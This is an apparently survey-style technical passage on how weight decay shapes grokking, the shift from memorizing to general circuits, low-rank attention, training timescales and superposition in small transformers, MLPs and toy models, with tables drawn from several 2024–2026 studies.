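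Let the general circuit have e = 2 and the memorizing one e = 1, and suppose the loss calls for a total output of 10. Weight decay then favors the split with the lowest total squared norm. Since P = (o/e)^(1/κ), each circuit costs

P² = (o/e)^(2/κ)

With κ = 1, a circuit's weight penalty is (o/e)², which grows at a rate of 2o/e² as its output increases. When the total penalty is smallest, this rate must be the same for both circuits, because otherwise shifting some output to the circuit with the lower rate would reduce the total. The outputs are therefore proportional to e², or 4 to 1, so the general circuit supplies 8 and the memorizing circuit supplies 2. The weaker circuit always keeps some output because its penalty grows very slowly when its output is near zero.

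With κ = 2, the weight penalty is o/e. Each unit of output adds 0.5 to the penalty if it comes from the general circuit and 1 if it comes from the memorizing circuit, however much each already supplies. Moving output to the general circuit therefore always lowers the penalty, so the solution with the lowest penalty uses only that circuit.

| Output from general circuit | Output from memorizing circuit | Cost if κ = 1 | Cost if κ = 2 | Cost if κ = 3 |
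|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 2.92 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 31.25 | 7.5 | 4.77 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 4.64 |

With κ = 3, using one circuit again gives the lowest weight penalty, but gradient descent might not reach that solution. A network that only memorizes has a penalty of 4.64, and moving half of its output to the general circuit raises this to 4.77, so the weights would have to get larger before they could get smaller.

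For κ below 2, the outputs are proportional to e^(2/(2−κ)). With κ = 1.5, the ratio is 16 to 1, and the weaker circuit's share falls toward zero as κ approaches 2. Varma and colleagues prove the general result for any number of circuits. They assume that every circuit gives the same outputs on the training data and that each has its own weights, although circuits in real networks often share weights.

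The experiments look more like a mixture of the general and memorizing circuits than a case where only one remains. The theoretical model would seem to predict a single remaining circuit, because a transformer's signal passes through several layers. But as the dataset grew, the ratio of the general circuit's logit to the memorizing circuit's rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude. These estimates probably attribute some of the memorizing circuit's output to the general circuit. If the two circuits do coexist, some memorization may remain however long training lasts, though with plenty of data it could be too weak to matter.

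The weight-decay coefficient λ does not appear in the formula for the split. Stronger decay lowers the network's final total output but does not change the weaker circuit's share. In this model, at least, stronger decay makes the final circuits smaller in norm but no more separate.

### Why weight decay lowers rank

Weight decay can also remove parts of a single circuit. Many computations in a transformer depend on the product of two weight matrices. In an attention head, one such product determines where the head attends, and another determines what it copies. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) showed that penalizing the squares of the weights in both matrices pushes their product toward low rank.

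Suppose a network needs a single number w = ab, where a and b are weights and the weight decay penalty is (a² + b²)/2. Because (|a| − |b|)² can't be negative, the penalty is at least |w|, and it equals |w| when a and b are the same size. For w = 4, the penalty is 4 if a = b = 2, but 8.5 if a = 4 and b = 1. If w were a single weight instead of a product, the penalty would be w²/2.

The difference matters most for small values. The penalty's pull on a single weight fades as the weight approaches zero, so the weight shrinks but rarely reaches zero. The pull on a product stays constant as the product shrinks, so a small product remains nonzero only if it lowers the loss enough to offset that pull.

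For matrices, the same argument applies to each independent direction of the product. If A and B are the two matrices and sᵢ are the singular values of ABᵀ (the strengths of its directions), then

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ Σ sᵢ

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The sum on the right is called the nuclear norm, and penalizing it is a standard way to obtain low-rank matrices. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, the matrix version of a and b having the same size. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this holds at every point where training could settle. If the weights stay bounded and the learning steps are very small, the gap between the two sides also shrinks exponentially during training. The pressure toward low rank therefore begins long before training converges.

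The result has an exact form for a two-layer linear network with squared-error loss and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the weight decay coefficient is λ, a pattern of strength s in the data ends up in the network with strength s − λ, or disappears if s is below λ. In a network with a single weight matrix, the pattern ends up with strength s/(1 + λ) and never disappears. The table compares the two networks for λ = 0.5.

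| Strength in the data | Product of two matrices | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |

The product has rank 3 and the single matrix has rank 5. This is the κ = 2 case again, since each direction's strength is a product of two weights and its weight decay penalty grows linearly with that strength. But here a direction's survival depends on how much it reduces the loss, not on whether it generalizes, so weight decay would remove a weak but real pattern and keep a strong coincidence in the training data.

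The exact results are for a penalty added to the loss, but most transformers are trained with AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the two methods settle at the same points under some simplifying assumptions, though with a different effective strength. They also trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW to recall which tokens had appeared together, and stronger decay consistently lowered the rank of both products. The same happened in a language model with 125 million parameters.

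### How long the change takes

These arguments mostly describe where training ends up. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong et al., 2026) derives how long training takes to get there and when it fails. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how easily small changes in the weights can change the network's outputs in a particular direction. If Λ, the kernel's strength in a given direction, is large, the network's features already represent that part of the task well.

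Weight decay prevents the network from matching its targets exactly, even when every training answer is correct. In their theory, the fraction of the target that remains as error in a given direction is

Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

where doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 2^D. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, a direction with Λ = 1 keeps an error of about 2%, and one with Λ = 0.02 keeps 50%. (Here λ is relative to the scale of the loss, so its values aren't comparable to those for AdamW.) The network's worst-represented directions therefore keep the largest share of error, and this error continues to produce gradients after the network has fitted its training data.

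Those gradients can strengthen the features that the task needs, while weight decay weakens them. For a network with one hidden layer, the combined effect is approximately

rate of change of Λ = 2λ · (c / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

where c depends on how important the direction is to the task and how strongly its error feeds back into the features. The network generalizes when Λ passes some threshold.

The λ at the front of this equation sets the speed. When decay is weak, the number of steps needed to generalize is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. This agrees with the earlier sweep on modular addition, in which λ multiplied by the number of epochs stayed roughly constant.

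Stronger decay also lowers the level at which Λ settles, which is √(λ² + c) − λ. If c = 1, this is about 0.90 for λ = 0.1 but only 0.41 for λ = 1. Suppose the network needs to reach a threshold of Λ = 0.5 to generalize. Then it never generalizes if λ is above a critical value of 0.75. Just below that value it still can, but the features grow more slowly as they approach the threshold, and the delay increases logarithmically as λ approaches 0.75. Even stronger decay can prevent the network from fitting its training data at all.

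To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small MLPs on addition modulo 23, varying the learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ). Networks with a small ηλ were still memorizing after 24,000 steps, those with an intermediate ηλ grokked, and those with very strong decay failed. In the networks that grokked, the time to generalize scaled with 1/(ηλ), as predicted. However, the researchers fitted the theory's boundaries to the same results, so the experiment tests the shape of the boundaries rather than their exact position.

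The theory assumes squared-error loss, a decay penalty inside the loss, and a homogeneous network, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that factor. Biases, normalization layers and standard attention generally violate the last assumption. The equation for Λ also treats each direction separately and assumes the feedback from error to features is positive. Still, the same 1/(ηλ) scaling appeared in a grid of 1,890 small transformers.

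That scaling alone doesn't show that a circuit has formed, because *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives it for linear models, whose features never change. The paper also shows that the type of decay matters. With a momentum of 0.95, which carries part of each update into the next, a penalty inside the loss made the slow phase about 21 times faster than AdamW-style decay with the same λ.

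### Small weights and readable circuits

Weight decay favors small weights, which are not necessarily easy to interpret. For example, suppose two weights x and y must satisfy 2x + y = 2. The solution (1, 0) is sparse, but (0.8, 0.4) has a smaller squared norm, 0.8 instead of 1, so weight decay favors using both weights. A penalty on the absolute values favors the sparse solution, whose absolute values sum to 1 instead of 1.2.

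*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) studies a larger version of this problem, where a model must recover a sparse list of numbers from a limited set of measurements. With the absolute-value penalty (ℓ1), the model fitted its data first and found the right list later. Ordinary weight decay also produced an abrupt change in the error, but the model still didn't generalize, because a penalty helps only if it favors a property that the right solution has.

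Notsawo's group also induced grokking in an MLP trained on modular addition, using ℓ1 and nuclear-norm penalties. With ℓ1, the ℓ2 norm of the weights rose as the network generalized, so a falling norm is not a reliable sign that a general circuit is taking over. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with ℓ1, but they trained a transformer.

A low norm does not seem necessary either. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled the weights of small MLPs after every step to keep their total norm fixed. The networks generalized at every tested norm within about 15% of the usual value, but a higher norm greatly increased the delay. This is compatible with the efficiency argument, because a network with a fixed norm can still increase its logits by moving weight to the more efficient circuit. The effect changed with layer normalization, which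 rescales the network's activity and so makes its outputs depend less on the size of the weights. Most language models have such layers, so their weight norm may be a weaker guide to what they are doing.

The weight decay penalty also doesn't depend on whether each feature has its own neuron. If a feature has weights (2, 0) on two neurons, rotating them by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 1.41), with the same squared norm of 4. The first version is easier to read, with a Gini coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0. In a linear network, rotating the next layer's weights to match leaves the output unchanged, so both versions have the same loss and the same penalty. Nonlinear neurons can make one version work better, but that difference comes from the loss.

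The efficiency argument also assumes a single task with a compact rule. Varma and colleagues point out that a language model needs many circuits at once, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and that these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how fast the model learns them. Efficiency is also harder to define when no circuit can fit the training data alone. Some facts a language model learns, such as people's dates of birth, follow no rule, so there is no general circuit for weight decay to favor over memorization. Weight decay might still make the model store these facts with less weight, or lose the rarest ones.

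## Varying weight decay and training time in small networks

According to the efficiency argument, stronger weight decay should bring a network to its general circuit sooner without changing which circuit it ends up with. Researchers can test this by varying the strength and timing of the decay and the length of training. In most of these experiments, they record only when test accuracy rises. In the few where they also examine the network's internals, the results are more complicated, and in one, stronger decay made the network harder to interpret.

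### How much decay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained MLPs with 384 combinations of settings on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The settings covered three widths, four learning rates from 0.001 to 0.03, four weight-decay coefficients from 0.1 to 3, and training sets containing between 30% and 97% of all pairs. Each combination had one run of up to 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that didn't diverge, 297 reached 95% test accuracy, and Kataria fitted a formula to the time they took:

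T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Here T is the number of steps, H is the width of the network and D is the share of all pairs in the training set. Doubling D divides T by about 4. Doubling the weight decay divides it by 1.6, doubling the learning rate by 1.4, and doubling the width by only 1.2. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T, so it describes the general trend better than it predicts any single run.

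The theory of timescales predicts that T is proportional to 1/(ηλ) when decay is weak, which would make both exponents −1. Kataria's are closer to zero, possibly for two reasons. The fit leaves out networks that had not generalized by step 150,000. These were more common at low λ, so excluding them understates how much weak decay slows generalization. The sweep also includes networks with so much training data that they had little delay for weight decay to shorten, which is consistent with Kataria's finding that the effect of decay weakens as the training set grows.

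Nearly all networks generalized when λ was 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did when λ was 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical value near 1, a network keeps memorizing however long it trains. The evidence is weak, because some networks with λ = 0.1 did generalize and the others might only have needed more time. According to the fitted formula, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 makes T about 4.4 times longer. A network that takes 35,000 steps at λ = 1 would need just over 150,000 at λ = 0.1 and would count as a failure. The limit on training time could therefore account for much of the boundary.

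Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, tested fewer settings but ran each several times and for longer, up to 400,000 steps in their weight-decay sweeps. Their networks learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the input pairs. The table shows their results for a four-layer MLP trained with SGD, a simpler optimizer than AdamW. The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalizing.

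| λ | Networks that generalized | Average delay (steps) | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,300 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,300 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | could not fit the training data | – |

The last column barely changes while λ increases 20-fold, as the theory predicts. At only twice the best value of λ, the networks can't learn their training examples. At the low end of the range, networks may again have failed because they ran out of time, since a network with λ = 0.00001 would need about two million steps if the product stayed near 20.

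The results for a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW were less regular. The average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at λ = 0.1 to 35,000 at λ = 0.5, again in rough proportion to 1/λ. At λ = 1, 2 and 5 it was 44,000, 65,000 and 24,000 steps. Manir and Rupa call λ = 5 the optimum, but those averages come from three networks each. When they trained five networks at λ = 1 and five at λ = 5, the average delay was 50,800 steps for both. Stronger decay seems to shorten the delay up to a point and then make little difference, at least in the range they tested.

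Weight decay can also distort comparisons between architectures. In another of their experiments, most of the two-layer MLPs generalized, as did three of five eight-layer networks with extra stabilizing features, but none of the five four-layer MLPs did. The four-layer MLPs used λ = 0.002, the same value at which wider four-layer networks couldn't fit their training data. With weaker decay, a higher learning rate and more neurons per layer, all five generalized, so the failure probably had more to do with the training settings than with depth.

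Manir and Rupa also measured the share of the embedding's energy (its squared size) in its five strongest frequencies, which is one measure of cleanliness. It was 98.5% in a transformer and about 75% in two MLPs. They suggest that attention promotes sparsity, but the transformer also had a different optimizer and weight decay, and they measured only one network of each kind. The two MLPs make a more informative comparison because they differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its input. One took about three times as long as the other to generalize (80,000 steps instead of 26,000), but their embeddings were almost equally clean by this measure (75.6% and 74.7%).

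### Changing decay after the network has generalized

Networks trained from scratch with different weight decay generalize at different times, which makes their internals hard to compare. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) avoided this problem by starting from a network that had already generalized and continuing its training with four levels of weight decay.

The task was to read a string of brackets and report, at each position, how many brackets were still open. For example, the answer after "(()(" is 2. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 150,000 weights on 50 strings and tested them on 5,000 others. With weight decay of λ = 1, the networks generalized after 600–1,400 steps. With no weight decay, they memorized the 50 strings and never generalized.

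The network seems to solve the task by counting. Its first-layer attention heads attend almost evenly to all earlier tokens, so each head computes an average. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, the average for "(()(" is 0.5, and multiplying by the four positions gives 2. In the networks that only memorized, the heads attend to particular positions instead.

Xu then tried with a linear probe to read the number of open brackets from the first layer's output. The probe's R² is the share of the variation in the true count that the probe's predictions explain.

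| Weight decay from the checkpoint onward | Test accuracy | R² of linear probe | Norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 97.3% | 0.987 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 0.898 | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 0.851 | 15.3 |
| 2 (doubled) | 98.5% | 0.709 | 14.3 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the linear probe missed more of the variation in the count as weight decay increased, from about 1% with no decay to 15% with the original decay and 29% with double that. A small nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, reached an R² of about 0.99 in every case. The network therefore kept the information, but stronger decay led it to encode the count in a way that a linear probe couldn't fully recover.

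The form of the new encoding is less clear. Xu also tried a quadratic probe, which can use squares and products of the network's activations, but it scored even lower than the linear probe, with an R² of 0.59. Xu concludes that the encoding is more complicated than any quadratic formula, but a quadratic probe normally includes the linear probe as a special case, so the lower score more likely means that it overfitted its training examples.

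The size of the effect at high decay is also uncertain. Xu reports that R² fell as low as 0.67 late in training in individual networks with the original decay, below the 0.709 for double decay. The large improvement after removing decay is harder to explain by chance.

This experiment is the clearest case of two measures of cleanliness moving in opposite directions. The network with no weight decay was the messiest of the four by weight norm, at more than two and a half times that of the unchanged network. Its attention was also slightly less even, and so further from the simple counting method, yet its count was the easiest to read with a linear probe. Linear readability isn't a sign of a general mechanism, since the probe did better on a network that had only memorized the training strings (0.95) than on one that had generalized (0.71). The memorizing network stored the count mostly along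 a single direction, while the general one spread it over several.

Xu suggests applying this result by training with strong decay until the network generalizes, then reducing the decay to make its representations easier to read. In the bracket network, this lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. No one knows whether it would work in a larger model, and the experiment did not measure whether the circuit became smaller or easier to separate from the rest of the network.

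### Learning and compression in the same network

Xu mainly wanted to explain what moves the weights at each stage of training. Xu found the direction in which the attention weights had recently moved the most and measured how much of the movement along it came from AdamW's gradient step and how much from its decay step.

Before the bracket network generalized, the gradient supplied 97.6% of the energy of this movement. Around the time of generalization, it supplied only 5.3%, and weight decay supplied the rest. The gradient's share also fell from 88.7% to 0.2% in a larger transformer that translated commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. Xu describes this as a switch from learning to compression. That description fits the larger transformer, where the gradient's share was still only 2% late in training. But in the bracket network the gradient's share rose back to 87%,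 so weight decay dominated only temporarily.

Xu also deleted the two main directions of movement from the bracket network's attention weights, which reduced its accuracy by 26–62 percentage points, depending on the stage of training. Deleting two random directions had no effect. Yet shifting the weights slightly along the main direction hardly changed the network's outputs. Xu calls this a paradox and argues that the network depends on where the direction points but not on how far the weights lie along it.

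There may be a simpler explanation. Weight decay shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, so it moves the weights along the weight vector itself. Deleting that direction removes a large part of the weights, while a small shift along it only makes them all slightly larger or smaller. Deleting a random direction is a poor comparison because it removes almost none of the weights. If so, the ablation shows only that the network needs its attention weights and doesn't identify a circuit.

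### When the decay acts

If weight decay only needs to favor one circuit over another, applying it for part of training might be enough. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, tested this with small transformers on a task that requires combining two operations. There are eight operations, each a fixed, random rearrangement of 16 symbols. The network sees a symbol and two operations and must give the result of applying one after the other. Ali trained it on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and tested it on the other 19. A network can learn each training pair separately, or it can learn the eight operations and how to combine them, but only the second method works on new pairs.

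Training lasted 20,000 steps. Ali applied either weak weight decay throughout or decay four times as strong for a quarter of the time, so the total decay was the same.

| When decay was active | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 15% |
| Steps 0–5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 5,000–10,000 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000–20,000 | 74% |
| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

The first quarter of training was the worst time to apply weight decay, and decay in a single later quarter worked about as well as decay throughout. The total amount of decay therefore doesn't determine the outcome on this task. Each figure is an average over three networks.

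Ali explains this with a simplified model in which memorization develops at a speed that does not depend on the size of the starting weights. The general solution depends on a product of two weight matrices, so it develops more slowly when the starting weights are small. Decay has no lasting effect if it comes before the two have separated. If it comes once memorization is complete but the general solution is still growing, it suppresses the memorized answers and the general solution takes over. After that, the theory says, decay is too late to help. This last prediction doesn't fit the results, because decay in the final quarter still raised accuracy to 74%. (The paper's summary lists this case as a failure, but the detailed results give 74% twice.)

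Moving the start of the window from step 0 to step 100 raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%, though with large differences between networks, and moving it to step 400 raised accuracy to 93%. Strong decay during the first few hundred steps seems more likely to be harmful than to have no effect, perhaps because it shrinks the starting weights before the network has learned anything. Weaker decay from the beginning was not harmful in these two-layer networks. Ali takes the results as evidence that decay does nothing at the very beginning. But the windows of steps 0–5,000 and 100–5,100 share 4,900 steps, so if decay did nothing during the first 100 steps, all of the improvement between them would have to come from the 100 extra steps at the end.

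The strength of the decay is hard to compare with other studies because it is unclear whether the experiments multiplied λ by the learning rate. Ali's published algorithm does, and at the learning rate of 0.003, a weight with no gradient would lose only about 6% of its value during a whole window. That seems too little to erase memorized answers. It also doesn't fit Ali's finding that constant decay only three times as strong as the best value stopped most networks from generalizing. If the experiments applied λ without the learning rate, as in Loshchilov and Hutter's original convention, the same weight would lose practically all of its value during a window, which fits the results much better.

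Ali also measured how many directions the attention heads' value matrices used after 20% of training, under constant weight decay. These matrices help determine what a head copies. The measure, called the participation ratio, is similar to effective rank and equals 64 if all 64 directions are equally strong.

| λ | Directions in use | Final accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 14% |
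| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 68% |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 93% |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 11% |

Stronger weight decay always lowered the rank, but accuracy was highest at intermediate decay. The networks with the lowest rank were among the worst at combining operations, so using low rank to identify a clean general circuit would have led to the wrong networks here.

Some of the timing results also held in other settings. In four-layer networks, weight decay in the middle of training gave about 50% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 10% for early decay and 15% for constant decay. The results varied widely, and some networks with well-timed decay still failed. With SGD instead of AdamW, decay in the second quarter of training gave 99% accuracy and constant decay gave 52%. Continuing decay after the network has found the general solution may therefore weaken that solution.

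The effect did not carry over to modular addition. A transformer generalized after about 700 steps with constant decay, but took about 3,500 when decay was active only from 10% to 60% of the way through training, perhaps partly because the decay started later. Both reached almost perfect accuracy. Ali also tried a harder version of the command-translation task, but no network produced a fully correct sequence on the test commands under any schedule. Timing seems to matter most when a network could learn either of two solutions, and it may be irrelevant when the network can learn only one.

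### Training for millions of steps

Xu's bracket network kept its accuracy after weight decay was removed, but much longer training without decay can be harmful. Prakash and Martin's digit-classifying MLP performed best after about a million steps, and its test accuracy fell to about 50% by ten million steps.

Prakash and Martin looked for the cause of the collapse by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, so no direction of the shuffled matrix should be much stronger than the rest. If one direction is still much stronger, a few weights must be extremely large. Prakash and Martin call these directions correlation traps. They found none before the collapse and an average of 7.5 in the first layer afterwards. One weight in that layer had reached about −14.8, far outside its earlier range.

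The strongest pattern in the first layer also changed. When the network was most accurate, this pattern was a smooth ring covering much of the image. After the collapse, it looked like the digit 8. Individual neurons also came to resemble digits, which suggests that the network had started to memorize typical training images. In this case, the memorizing component developed after the network had generalized and was not left over from early training.

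A weight decay of 0.01 reduced the number of traps in the first layer to two and left only a slight drop in accuracy. At the experiment's learning rate, this decay halves a weight that receives no gradient from the loss about every 140,000 steps. This is slower than in most grokking experiments, but fast enough that over ten million steps a weight could stay very large only if the training loss kept it large.

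Prakash and Martin also trained a transformer on addition modulo 113, much like the one Nanda and colleagues decoded. Because the finished circuit is known, the effect on its cleanliness is easier to see. The table shows the share of energy in the network's three main frequencies at three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Test accuracy | Share in the embedding | Share in the attention keys |
|---|---|---|---|
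| Before generalizing | 13% | 28% | 3% |
| After generalizing | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| After the collapse | 60% | 12% | 14% |

An attention head determines how much attention a token gets by comparing the token's key with a query, so the keys are part of the circuit. The first figure for the keys, 3%, covers only the frequency that was among the strongest at that point. The network had become very sparse by the time it generalized, but lost almost all of that sparsity with further training.

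The rotation circuit remained after the collapse. Averaged over all pairs of numbers, the right answer still had the highest logit, and the same three frequencies were still the strongest. The network seems to have kept its general mechanism while activity at other frequencies, the residue that shrinks during cleanup, grew until it changed many individual answers.

The experiment doesn't show whether weight decay would have prevented this, because Prakash and Martin do not state how much decay the transformer had. The abstract overstates the collapse by describing it as a return to chance. Chance would be 10% for the digits and under 1% for modular addition, well below the 50% and 60% that the networks still achieved. Even so, both cases contradict the idea that longer training can only make a circuit cleaner.

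### Generalizing without weight decay

A network doesn't always need weight decay to generalize, as the million-step run by Power and colleagues showed. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer MLP without weight decay on 80% of a modular addition table, and it reached perfect test accuracy.

So much training data makes the task considerably easier. Merrill and colleagues noticed a shortcut, which is to reverse a pair from the training set. It works for about 80% of the unseen pairs here, but for only about 30% when the network trains on 30% of the table. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments in which networks with less data needed weight decay.

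Hwang and Park argue that networks generalize because they learn such symmetries. For addition, they tested whether a network gives the same prediction for a + b as for b + a, and for (a + b) + c as for a + (b + c). The difference between these predictions shrank as test accuracy rose. Across 20 runs per task, networks whose predictions became consistent enough reliably reached perfect accuracy. When they added a term to the loss that penalized inconsistency, the MLP without weight decay generalized up to 100 times faster.

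They divide training into memorization, learning the symmetries, and a final stage in which the embedding settles into a simple shape such as a circle. They think weight decay matters mainly in the final stage, where it favors small weights and fewer dimensions. Nanda and colleagues also attribute cleanup to weight decay, but they think it drives circuit formation as well. Both groups could be right in their own settings. With plenty of data, the examples alone may teach the rule, and weight decay only simplifies the result. With less data, a network that has already memorized every example may need weight decay to change at all.

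### Memorization that decay can't remove

In nearly all of these tasks, every training answer follows from the rule, so memorized answers become redundant once the network has learned it. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) gave a share of the training pairs random wrong answers, which a network can fit only by memorizing them.

Two-layer networks were trained on half of the addition table modulo 113. In most experiments, the weight decay coefficient λ was 0.1 and training lasted 200,000 epochs, long enough for weight decay alone to shrink a weight to a few billionths of its original value. The larger networks still fitted the wrong labels in the training data, and when most labels were wrong, they also did badly on unseen pairs.

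Yet these networks had learned a nearly complete addition circuit, and memorization was overriding its answers. Liu and Lu showed this by keeping only the strongest frequency in each hidden neuron's weights. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the resulting network was almost perfect on unseen pairs. The removed frequencies could still reproduce many of the wrong answers but were of little use on new pairs.

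The general and memorizing parts used different frequencies but shared many neurons. Liu and Lu also tried sorting whole neurons into a general group and a memorizing group, using a method that doesn't require knowing the task. Keeping only the general group improved accuracy on new pairs, but by less than filtering frequencies did, because of this overlap. A researcher who didn't know about the frequencies might conclude that the network had no clean circuit.

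Stronger weight decay made networks of a given size less able to memorize wrong labels, and they often gave the true answer even for mislabeled training pairs. Weight decay can therefore suppress memorization that would lower the training loss, but only if the network fits less of its training data.

### From small tasks to larger models

These experiments provide limited evidence about cause. The sweeps of Kataria and of Manir and Rupa show that stronger decay usually makes small networks generalize sooner, unless it is so strong that they can't learn. But the time at which a network generalizes is a poor measure of its circuit. Xu's comparison gives better evidence about internals because all four continuations started from the same weights, but it measured readability rather than the circuit's size or how separate it was. A more direct test would continue training from one checkpoint with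 different levels of decay, then use ablation to find the smallest circuit in each resulting network.

Cleanup may also be easier in small tasks with exact rules than elsewhere. The rule for modular addition covers every case, so weight decay can remove the memorized answers without raising the training loss much. In text, many facts follow no rule, so removing them would raise the loss, and the gradient opposes the decay.

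The amount of decay also differs. Manir and Rupa's transformers needed a total decay, ηλT, of about 20 to generalize at λ = 0.1. A language model trained for 100,000 steps with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1 would reach only 3, which leaves about 5% of an idle weight's original value. If the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does, even more would remain. A language model may therefore finish training with a good deal left that the same weight decay would eventually have removed.

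## Weight decay and feature overlap in toy models

A circuit can be free of memorized answers and still be hard to read because its features may overlap. Overlap is difficult to measure in a language model because nobody has a complete list of the model's features. Researchers therefore use toy models, whose features they choose themselves, to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Weight decay strongly affects these models, but depending on the experiment, it separates features, reduces the number of neurons with a single meaning, or pushes related features together.

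### Too many features, too few dimensions

The standard toy model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It receives a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the original list:

y = ReLU(WWᵀx + b)

Here Wᵀx is the compressed version, and row i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. If the row is zero, the model does not represent that feature. If two rows are not at right angles, activating one feature also changes the output for the other. The ReLU and the bias b can filter out some of this interference.

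For example, suppose the model has to fit two features into one dimension and represents them in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). When only the first feature is active, x = (1, 0) and WWᵀx = (1, −1). The ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the output matches the input exactly. When both are active, with x = (1, 1), they cancel and the output is (0, 0). Overlap therefore causes little error if features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active, because two are seldom active together.

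Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. In their main experiments, the model had 1,000 independent features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. It was trained on new examples at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorize. They tried ten decay coefficients from −1 to 1. A positive coefficient shrinks every row of W in the usual way. A negative one pulls each row toward a length of 1, which keeps rare features from disappearing.

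They measured the result by the fraction of features that the model represents:

φ½ = (number of rows of W longer than ½) / n

With positive decay, row lengths were close to either 0 or 1, so the exact threshold hardly matters. In a model with n = 1,000 features and m = 100 dimensions, at most 100 features can be at right angles to each other, so φ½ is about 0.1 without superposition and 1 if the model represents every feature. Large weight decay brought φ½ close to m/n, the level without superposition, while small or negative decay brought it close to 1.

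### Separation by leaving features out

Large weight decay separates the features by removing most of them, starting with the rarest. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a feature has a dimension to itself and is active in a fraction p of examples, and the model recovers a share s of its value, where s is the squared length of its row. With the feature values that Liu and colleagues used, the expected error is about (4/3)·p·(1 − s)². If weight decay adds a penalty of λs, the total is lowest at

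s = 1 − 3λ/(8p)

or at zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.008, a feature that is active in 10% of examples keeps 97% of its strength and one that is active in 1% keeps 70%. Any feature active in less than 0.3% of examples disappears. The experiments used AdamW, so their thresholds differ, but they also kept the common features and lost the rare ones.

This separation raises the model's loss. When features don't overlap, the loss is roughly proportional to the total frequency of the features the model leaves out. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words, a model that keeps the 100 most common of 1,000 features misses 31% of all feature occurrences. In larger runs with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues found much lower losses with strong superposition than with weak. Training for up to 80,000 steps instead of 20,000 did not change the final loss.

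The models came closest to the ideal of representing only the m most common features, at right angles to each other, when the weight decay coefficient was around 0.5. Smaller values could leave some overlap, and larger values removed features that the model had room to represent perfectly.

A model can also drop features without separating the rest. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) varied the width of the same toy model instead of the weight decay. The model had 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow models represented only some of the features, but always more than they had dimensions, so the features they kept still overlapped. A low φ½ therefore means that features are missing, but finding out whether the rest overlap requires checking the angles between them.

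### Overlap in language models

Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding as its direction. Every row had a nonzero length, and the vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens while the models have at most several thousand dimensions, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as in the toy model. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, this means a typical overlap of about 3%.

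This evidence covers only the unembedding, where the result is almost unavoidable. If a token's row were zero, the model could not adjust that token's score to the context. Features inside the model could be arranged differently. Still, developers normally use some weight decay in pretraining, and the usual amounts evidently don't remove this overlap. Liu and colleagues did not study why.

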